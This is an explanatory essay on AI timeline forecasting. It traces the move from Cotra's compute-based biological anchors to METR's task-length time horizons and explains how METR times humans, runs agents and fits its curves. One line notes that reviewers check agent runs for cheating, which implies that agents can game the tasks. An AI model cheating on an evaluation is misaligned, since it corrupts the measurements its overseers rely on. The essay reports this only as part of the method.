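# Task-length and benchmark trends as evidence that this decade is decisive

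## What does it mean to call this decade decisive, and what did the claim first rest on?

The decisive-decade claim is that roughly the next ten years will shape the long-term future far more than a typical decade does. Its supporters' main reason is that artificial intelligence able to do most human work may arrive within that time. Researchers who study this prospect often speak of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

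The claim joins four premises:

1. Very capable AI arrives within the decade.
2. Its arrival changes the world greatly.
3. The effects last, so that later generations cannot simply undo them.
4. People acting now can alter those effects.

The claim needs all four premises. Without lasting effects, the decade could be dramatic and still matter no more in the long run than the one after it. If nobody could alter the outcome, the decade would matter a great deal but give nobody a reason to act differently. Doubts about the premises also compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, ends up with about 41% for the whole claim.

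Most of the recent argument is about the arrival date, because that is where people have something to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. When such a quantity grows at a steady percentage rate, researchers describe its growth by its doubling time, the calendar time it takes to double. These trends bear mainly on the first premise. They bear slightly on the second, since faster progress leaves less time to adapt, and hardly at all on whether the effects last or whether anyone can steer them.

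The claim is older than these trends. Its first dates came from estimates of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

### From a century to a decade

In the best-known early version of the claim, the decisive period was a century. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI, argued in *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021) that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity. He was thinking of AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress, which he thought more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

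Karnofsky's series already contains all four premises. In the summary on his blog, Cold Takes, he described how such AI could cause an explosion in productivity and very quickly bring about a future that most people place thousands of years away. He based the permanence of the effects on the idea that whatever force prevails could found extremely stable civilisations. *The Most Important Century*, his introduction to the series, describes them filling the galaxy for billions of years. He was least sure about the power to act. He thought that people alive now have a chance to affect the outcome, but that many of the things they might do could make it better or worse, and it is hard to tell which.

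Later writers have replaced Karnofsky's "century" with "decade". The rest of the argument can stay the same, so nearly all the extra support the new claim needs is for the earlier date. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* reported a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, all from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. On those figures, the argument's first premise is likely to hold for the century but unlikely to hold for the decade, even one that runs to 2036.

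Open Philanthropy used the forecast to guide its decisions, because even an unlikely outcome can be worth acting on. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told Filan (2021) that the threshold that mattered for those decisions was whether one could make a good case for a chance in the tens of percent of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If so, funders could guess which institutions would build the technology, and perhaps what kind of system it would be, and could spend on specific plans. If the case was plausible only for 40 to 80 years ahead, she would have leaned towards slow, broad investments such as work with high-school students. The date therefore also affects the fourth premise, because it determines which actions have time to work.

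### The brain as a yardstick

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when somebody could afford the compute to train a single model that, copied widely, would have transformative effects. She used that year as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, assuming that compute is the scarcest ingredient. She did not think transformative AI had to arrive this way. Several specialised systems might have the same effects sooner, and a shortage of data or suitable training environments might cause delays. She told Filan that the required effect was economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

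The first step is to estimate how much computation the brain does, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had studied separately. Cotra told Filan that Carlsmith's central figure, roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, assumes that a synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. The brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. The usual objection is that the brain does more computation than this estimate counts. Carlsmith's range ran from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

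Cotra then adjusted the brain estimate to fit a machine of 2020. Engineers tend to do worse than evolution (a camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and has fewer pixels), so she raised the requirement by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). She then lowered it by one order because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does. This gave 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much as a person would in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time.

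This is what it would take to run such a model. Training costs vastly more, because a neural network starts out knowing nothing and has to adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, over an enormous number of examples. Cotra estimated the training cost with a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the compute per subjective second, centred on 10^16.
- P is the number of parameters. In existing networks the ratio of compute to parameters stays roughly constant as they grow, and by dividing F by about 30 she got 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
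- K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train P parameters. K and α come from machine-learning theory and from past training runs.
- H is the effective horizon length: how many subjective seconds the model must act before it learns whether it did well. One such stretch counts as one data point.

Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that plays the strategy game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute match first. A student who works on a hard maths problem for an hour before checking the answer has a horizon of an hour, and an animal that lives for years before it reproduces, or fails to, has a horizon of years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible for a transformative task, and the median training compute ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP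 depending on H.

Much of this depends on whether long work can be broken into short pieces. Karnofsky gave the example of an essay. If a model can learn to write a good next sentence, it can write the whole essay by repeating that step, without being trained on a million whole essays. For this reason, some technical reviewers thought Cotra was too conservative here, and Karnofsky agreed. Cotra argued for long horizons on the grounds that a transformative model may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, with no shorter signal to learn them from.

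Effective horizon length, which is how long it takes for a model to get feedback while it is learning, is easy to confuse with the time horizon in today's trend charts, which describes what a finished system can do. The two are related, though, as METR, the research organisation behind the best-known time-horizon measurements, lists the biological anchors work among its forerunners in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

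### Six anchors

The formula above yields three of Cotra's six estimates, one each for short, medium and long horizons. The other three start elsewhere in biology.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain does while a baby grows into an adult. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander calculates it as 10^15 FLOP/s over about 10^9 seconds, or some 30 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP. At his estimated 2020 price of about a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, that much compute would cost $10 million. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without transforming the world, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Cotra raised the central estimate to about 10^28 FLOP because machine-learning systems need far more practice than people do. She still gave the anchor little weight, reasoning that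 if a transformative model cost only a million dollars, somebody would already have built one.

But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped to learn well, so the evolution anchor also counts the computation that went into evolving it. Alexander's version multiplies 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 FLOP/s per animal, about the level of a nematode worm, to get 10^41 FLOP. Nobody, including Cotra, treats this estimate as precise, and it is mainly used as something close to an upper bound.

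The genome anchor lies in between. It is based on the assumption that researchers could search for a compact set of instructions that develops into a capable mind, with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5 × 10^8), and that each trial would take years of subjective time. Cotra gave it less weight because machine learning in 2020 did not work that way.

| Anchor | Biological guide | Central estimate, FLOP | Weight |
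|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
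| Evolution | All ancestors since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The central estimates come from Epoch AI and the weights from Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI reverses the weights for the short and long horizons, giving them 15% and 20% respectively. The missing 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the forecast and drew nearly all the criticism. When she gave every anchor equal weight, the median barely moved, but the probability for the next five or ten years, which a claim about this decade depends on, changed a good deal.

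### From compute to a year

The medium-horizon anchor shows how the pieces fit. Its horizons run from 10^3 to 10^6 subjective seconds, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 3 × 10^4 seconds, a little over eight hours. Alexander sums up Cotra's formula as H × 10^30 FLOP, which with F at 10^16 implies about 10^14 data points. So the model needs

10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

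At a dollar per 10^17 FLOP, that training run would have cost $3 × 10^17 in 2020, far more than all the wealth in the world. Three trends make the run affordable over time.

**Algorithmic progress** means that better methods reach the same result with less compute. A study of image-recognition systems had found that the compute required fell 44-fold over seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress on a harder and less familiar problem, with the compute required halving every two to three years.

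She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. It had recently been taking closer to three or four, but she had heard promising reports about upcoming chips.

Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend on a training run started from the most expensive known run, for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, which had cost a little over $1 million. She extrapolated to $1 billion by 2025, then assumed spending would double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

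If the requirement and the price each halve every two and a half years, the cost of the run halves every 15 months. It falls to about $1,200 trillion by 2030 and $4.6 trillion by 2040, when the most anyone would spend is around $180 billion. The cost first matches what someone would spend in 2043 or 2044, at somewhere above half a trillion dollars. Cotra also made each trend level off eventually, which can only make the date later.

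The anchors differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude before adjustment, yet four of the six give dates within 20 years of 2050, which was also where surveys and forecasting sites pointed at the time. Alexander wondered whether this agreement reflected the truth or whether everyone was drifting towards a comfortable number. At least some of the agreement is built into the arithmetic. While all three trends run at full speed, every extra factor of ten in required compute delays the crossing by only about two and a half years, so a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than eight years.

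The compression stops once spending and algorithmic progress reach their limits. Each factor of ten then takes much longer, so the high anchors respond to changes in the inputs very differently from the low ones. Alexander tried a set of inputs he liked better, some faster and some slower than Cotra's, and the overall median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But with those inputs, the long-horizon and evolution anchors probably implied no transformative AI this century. That fits the complaint in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, that modest changes to the parameters can shift the result by decades. The speed of the trends matters more than the starting point, and Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which turned out to be her least accurate input. She had assumed about 30% a year, while Astral Codex Ten's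 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts it at 200%.

The weighted average of the anchors gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her distribution for the training requirement alone covered some 22 orders of magnitude. She also thought the model's probabilities were somewhat too high for the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles would matter most, and too low for the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found more efficient routes.

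### Davidson's model and the history of growth

Tom Davidson, who worked on the same Open Philanthropy team, kept Cotra's training requirements in his 2023 post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* but no longer assumed that progress follows curves fixed in advance. He used a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research spending produces new ideas but each idea is harder to find than the one before. Rising investment in AI can then speed up the progress that makes the next system affordable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives his median as 2043, nine years before Cotra's original median. Cotra moved hers to about 2040 in 2022. Both dates put the likely arrival within the working lives of people now in their thirties, but neither makes it likely in the 2020s.

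The claim also rested on long-run economic history. In Karnofsky's account on Cold Takes, for most of the past more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources, so growth kept accelerating. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when richer societies stopped having more children as their output grew. AI that does research could restore the loop, since extra output can buy more copies of the AI. In standard growth models, fully automating innovation makes productivity go to infinity this century, and Karnofsky took this to mean that the economy could run up against physical limits within decades. He added that the present rate of growth is a recent exception, and that the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years.

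This supports the second premise much more than the first. If the loop closes, the world changes enormously, but the history is little help in predicting when a machine will be able to close it. Full automation of innovation also matters, because any step in research that still needs people, whose numbers no longer rise with output, limits the rest. Some forecasters still read a date off the curve of world output and averaged it with Cotra's. A commenter under *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her report, thought this was a mistake and wanted everyone to start from variations on her model instead. The commenter compared her model to a proper climate model and considered it much better than the seemingly cruder method of plotting AI performance over time and extending the line.

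Cotra had also decided against extrapolating from how impressive AI seemed because, she told Filan, people who did so could not agree on what to plot. One would say that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and had a thousand years to go. Another would say that it had solved vision, hearing and language and needed only a few years to put them together. She expected an honest survey of all such measures to leave more uncertainty than estimates based on the brain did. Her objection was to the lack of a unit for measuring what AI can do, not to extrapolation itself, since her own model extends three curves for decades.

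## Why did measured trends take the place of compute models?

By 2025 forecasters had the kind of measure that Cotra could not find in 2020, and several of the best known among them trusted it more than any comparison with the brain. Their views changed in stages, and Cotra was among the first to revise her forecast.

### From the brain to the benchmark

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for what the AI would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since that would speed up everything else. If the field were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI developers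 that made it ten times as fast would cut the wait to one year. The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. A model that works on AI code can stick to tasks like those in its training, so it has less need to master unfamiliar skills quickly. That need had been her main argument for long horizons, which take more compute.

Benchmarks played only a small part in the first ten-year revision. AI had improved faster than forecasters predicted on several tests, mainly MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects). Cotra counted this in favour of earlier dates, but she attributed her changes largely to thinking and talking to people rather than to events.

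Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the benchmarks a bigger role in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He counted orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He estimated that physical compute and algorithms were each adding half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He added further gains from what he called "unhobbling", which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it work step by step or use tools.

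To judge how much each order of magnitude of compute improved AI, Aschenbrenner looked at earlier models instead of the brain. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright secondary-school student. He also cited benchmarks such as MATH, where the best scores rose from about 5% to over 90% in roughly three years. He argued that if effective compute grew as much in the next four years as it had in the last four, capabilities should improve by a similar amount, making it plausible that AI would be doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

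Aschenbrenner's scale is the weak point, because school ages are not a unit of measurement and nobody knows whether the step from student to researcher is as large as the step from preschooler to student. Unhobbling is also hard to measure in orders of magnitude. He had a good estimate of how fast the inputs were growing but only a loose comparison for predicting what they would produce.

In March 2025, METR introduced time horizons, which measure AI ability in units of human working time. GPT-4's time horizon, for instance, is about four minutes of a professional's work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, identifies this outside scale as the key idea of METR's chart.

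Within a week, Benjamin Todd (2025), co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was calling it the most important graph for forecasting AI. He thought it explained why AI models could answer science questions better than many experts yet had automated very little office work. Todd argued that most valuable work consists of long projects in which somebody has to figure out what needs doing and then coordinate with other people for weeks. Even putting up a shelf involves choosing a design, hiring someone, agreeing a price and checking the result. A model that can manage only an hour of work helps an employee a little, while one that can manage several weeks of work could be supervised like an employee.

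Todd had already seen a hint of this in RE-Bench, METR's earlier set of seven research-engineering tasks. In late 2024 an AI agent beat human experts when both had two hours, but with more time it stopped improving while the humans kept improving. He thought this result shortened the timelines of the forecasters he follows more than any other that year. He extended METR's trend and projected that AI would complete tasks of several weeks by late 2028, at a 50% success rate.

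Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, called the chart probably the most important single piece of evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what a skilled person can. He also immediately argued that the trend should speed up. Neither he nor Todd had waited for an independent check of the measurements, so their enthusiasm is better evidence of how much forecasters had wanted such a chart than of its accuracy.

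### What biological anchors got wrong

When Alexander reviewed biological anchors on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. By then, most of the debate was over dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Yet he thought much of Cotra's reasoning had held up. AI had improved largely because companies built giant data centres, as she expected, and she had been fairly close on how much they would spend and how fast the price of compute would fall. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

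Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 looks like a slip, because it is also the figure he gives for the measured growth of physical compute alone. Cotra's long-run rates for spending, prices and algorithms multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5), or about 2.5-fold a year.

The difference matters a great deal over the distance involved, which Alexander puts at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a steady rate from 2020, the arithmetic is as follows:

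| Growth assumed | Effective compute, per year | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.5× | 31 | 2051 |
| Measured physical compute, Cotra's algorithmic progress | 4.8× | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's physical compute, measured algorithmic progress | 5.6× | 16 | 2036 |
| Both as measured | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

This calculation is crude because it leaves out the much faster rise in spending that Cotra expected up to 2025 and the slowdown she expected later. But the first row is close to her median, and the last is close to many current forecasts. The calculation also suggests that the error in physical compute mattered nearly as much as the one in algorithms. The physical compute error arose partly because Cotra ignored the length of training runs, which also affects the total. Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her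 very close, but here it leaves a gap of about four years.

The image-recognition study behind Cotra's figure for algorithms implied a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, well short of 3. She went lower still because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but had no such target for transformative AI. Later research suggested adjusting upward instead, because measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Recognising images at the 2012 standard was an easy task by then. Cotra knew of only one other paper that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, so she had little other evidence.

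John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with measured growth rates from Epoch AI, and Alexander reports that the update moved its date for AGI to 2030. The growth rates alone accounted for only part of the change, bringing full automation of the economy forward from about 2040 to late 2034. Most of the rest came from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Using that estimate as the starting point for how much further AI had to go lowered the effective compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. Still, even within a compute model, estimates of what AI could already do had begun to replace comparisons with the brain.

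David Schneider-Joseph raised another problem with the brain comparison in a comment that Alexander republished in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged machine learning to be about two and a half orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Even at the slow rate Cotra assumed, 20 years of algorithmic progress would improve efficiency by a factor of about 250, almost as large as the whole adjustment. Alexander had not heard the point before and wondered whether everyone had missed it.

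Other critics were closer to right than they could have known. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a model that looked elaborate depended on one or two numbers, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander does not think that has happened. But Yudkowsky argued for earlier dates because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, and the first possibility looks right so far.

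Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defends the method as useful for setting bounds. The method has held up well as an argument against assuming that transformative AI must be centuries away. It did worse at the early end of the range, which is the part that matters for a claim about this decade. Alexander notes that it gave a less than 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the current median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for things like algorithmic progress instead of ranges that change over time.

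### Why forecasters preferred the trends

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that AGI forecasts based on comparisons with the brain have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used such comparisons to predict AGI in the late 2020s. (Hans Moravec, using the same method, predicted 2010 in 1988 and changed this to 2040 in 1999.) But the AI Futures Project switched to benchmark results because it thought that by 2025 they were better evidence of how much effective compute AGI would need.

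Measured trends replaced only part of the AI Futures Project's compute model, which still relies on effective compute. The group explains in its August 2026 update that the original version used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder would require. Earlier compute models had based that requirement on the human brain. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

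One advantage of a trend is that people can check it as new models come out. Each release adds a point to METR's chart, whereas nobody could have learned much about a forecast for 2052 from a single new model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a forecast that can be checked this way. Its author had expected somewhat more progress on software tasks that year, and suspected that the recent burst of speed was a one-off jump with the release of OpenAI's o3. He therefore forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which would bring two-week tasks within reach around the start of 2028.

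However, even with frequent data, the forecast date still depends on the forecasters' model. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures forecasters moved their median date for the full automation of coding later by three to five years. They said that changes to their model, chiefly in how much AI speeds up AI research, had affected their views more than new evidence had. A single jump and a lasting acceleration can also look the same in the data for a year or more, which is when forecasters most want to distinguish them.

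Forecasting from a trend also avoids estimating what the brain does, although it requires a guess about how long a time horizon would be enough. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team guessed AI would begin seriously improving itself at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months, and he warns that the equivalent on METR's chart could be quite different. An error in this guess changes the forecast less than an error about the brain would. Raising the required horizon from a month of work to a year, a factor of 12, adds about three and a half doublings, or about two years at METR's original doubling time of seven months. Carlsmith's range for the brain covered four orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about ten years at Cotra's rates.

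Reasoning models gave forecasters another reason to look at results. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Some of their ability therefore comes from compute used while working on a task. A total of training compute leaves that out, but a time horizon reflects improvement from any source. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. Yet Todd reports that the time horizon METR measured rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to just under an hour for o1, an early reasoning model.

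Alexander accepts that time horizons began to rise faster around 2024, but doubts that this caused much of the error in Cotra's forecast, because the gain was probably small compared with twelve orders of magnitude. That seems fair for a forecast centred on 2052, but even a gain worth a year or two is important for one centred on 2030. The gain may not be repeatable, though, because run-time compute has to be paid for again with every task, and at some point it costs more than hiring a person.

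### What the compute models had that a trend line lacks

In Cotra's model, growth in effective compute drives progress, so a critic can work out how the forecast date would change if spending stalled. The model also has an endpoint, the amount of compute required for transformative AI. Both assumptions may be wrong, but they are explicit enough for critics to dispute.

METR's trend line has no such parts. The researchers estimate each model's time horizon from its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no role in these estimates. The exponential growth appears only when the researchers plot the results against time. This makes the pattern more convincing as an observation, since the method did not assume it, but the method also doesn't explain why the growth happened or how long it will last.

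To extend the line, forecasters therefore have to consider again the causes of progress that compute models included. Todd thought the trend would more likely than not continue until 2028, because he expected investment in compute and research to keep rising until then. He also expected progress to slow if AGI had not arrived by around 2030. Neither belief comes from the chart. The AI Futures forecasters objected that a straight extrapolation ignores possible limits on chips, energy and investment, as well as the chance that AI will speed up its own development. They included both in their model.

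The endpoint is harder to replace. People argued about whether the required compute in Cotra's model was right, but with METR's trend they also have to argue about what ability is required. Todd could imagine AI in 2030 that completes half of well-defined month-long tasks but still cannot be relied on for messier work that depends on a lot of background knowledge. Human managers would then limit how much changed, and people could reasonably call the same point on the chart either the start of an economic transformation or a very good assistant.

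### How far the chart travelled

The chart still drew attention outside AI forecasting. In an April 2026 New York Times report, reprinted by The Indian Express, Kevin Roose described it as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. METR, which Cotra had recently joined, was then a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley. Roose compared its chart to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip keeps doubling at a regular rate, and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the longest time horizon. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told him that the researchers had not expected such a clear trend.

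Roose also reported a joke that the chart was holding up the world's stock market, and linked it to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies had spent on data centres and chips. The chart can hardly have started that spending, since Cotra had projected in 2020, five years before METR published it, that the cost of training runs would rise steeply. It may have encouraged investors to keep investing, but Roose offers no evidence of how much.

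He was more careful about what the chart measures. It covers programming and AI research tasks, and doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely AI is to take over. MIT Technology Review had called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Still, optimists concluded from it that AGI was close, and people worried about AI safety concluded that disaster was close. METR's researchers, who knew the measurements best, also disagreed about what came next. When Roose asked them how likely it was that AI would begin rapidly improving itself that year, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%.

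Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart also helped to encourage calls for a slowdown in AI development before the idea became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. They name Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Senator Bernie Sanders among those making such calls. They also report that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the long record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. That curve gave governments and scientists a common picture of the problem, and Steinhardt suggested that METR's chart could do the same for the risks of AI.

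The comparison with the Keeling Curve fits the time-horizon chart's public role better than its scientific standing. Nguyen and Fithian note that the Keeling Curve records a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the tasks and the method used to fit the data. Physicists also had a theory connecting carbon dioxide to warming decades before Charles Keeling began measuring the gas in 1958. No comparable theory connects a time horizon of a week or a month to a particular effect on the world.

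## How is task length measured, and how fast has it grown?

To estimate a time horizon, METR first has skilled people and AI systems attempt the same computer tasks. It records how long the people take on each task and how often each AI succeeds.

### The tasks

TH1, the first version of the task suite, had 170 tasks from three sources, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes:

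- SWAA, short for software atomic actions, has 66 single steps from a software developer's work. Each takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In a three-second example, the AI has to pick out the shell script from four files called run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md.
- HCAST supplied 97 longer tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. In a 56-minute example, the AI writes a program that converts data from one format to another, and has to work out the conversion rules from sample files.
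- RE-Bench supplied its seven research-engineering problems, all of which METR counts as eight hours long. In one of them, the AI has to repair a language model with damaged embeddings, the numbers that stand for words inside the model.

A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as setting up a common open-source package. Tasks of about an hour start to resemble small jobs that somebody might pay for separately. An eight-hour task can be a valuable project, such as speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. The AI has to make it run 30 times faster by rewriting part of it for a graphics processor.

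METR created SWAA because the other tasks were too hard for models from before 2023. GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% horizon of two seconds. The early part of the trend therefore comes from very short questions and the later part from whole projects. METR's researchers saw success rates jump at the one-minute mark, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. To check whether this distorted the long-run trend, they fitted a trend to the 2023 to 2025 models without SWAA and extended it backwards. It agreed with the trend since 2019.

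Every task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. This keeps the comparison between people and AI fair, but it leaves out a lot of ordinary work.

### Timing the people

A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it, called its baseline time. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They spent a total of 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the TH1 tasks.

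These people generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. They were new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. Somebody who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times by multiplying the *n* completion times together and taking the *n*th root. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits a measure in which doublings matter, because two hours is twice the faster time and half the slower one. It also limits the effect of one very slow person.

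Only successful attempts count towards the time, and people succeeded in just 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks because it had no usable times for them. A person can always keep improving the result of a RE-Bench task, so METR fixed the length of these tasks at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

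### Running the AI

A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it act, see the result and act again. The model and scaffold together make up an AI agent. METR first adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks so that the agent doesn't fail for trivial reasons, then runs it on the larger test set.

In the original research, each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR now uses six runs per task, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR converts every result to a pass or a fail. On HCAST, an agent passes if it reaches the same target score that the people were given. Reviewers then check the runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks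 per model.

Some tasks are very similar, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks thus counts four times as much as a single task unlike any other, instead of 16 times as much.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In the original data, the logarithm of the human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 100% and 0%:

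p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

- p is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.
- β is the slope. A high β means that the agent is reliable up to roughly its horizon and then fails almost everything. A low β means that its success rate falls slowly, so it fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

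The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. It fits each agent separately, so adding a new one doesn't change the horizons of the others.

Test designers often use a similar curve in item response theory, a method for estimating how hard exam questions are and how able the candidates are. They usually estimate a question's difficulty from the candidates' answers. METR instead sets the difficulty in advance, using human time, so it can express the result in minutes and hours. This approach assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, but Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

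Once METR has h and β, it can calculate the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### One model worked through

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. That figure comes from an analysis by METR (2026), whose results also imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two numbers are enough to find the slope:

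70 = 719 × (1/4)^(1/β)

β = ln 4 / ln(719/70) = 1.386 / 2.329 ≈ 0.595

A two-hour task is one-sixth as long as the 50% horizon. The odds of success are 6^0.595, or about 2.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 74%.

A 48-hour task is four times as long as the horizon. The odds of success are (1/4)^0.595, or about 0.44 to 1, which is a probability of about 30%.

The two-hour prediction lies well inside the range that METR tested. None of METR's tasks at the time was longer than 30 hours, so the 48-hour prediction depends entirely on the success rate continuing to fall along the same curve.

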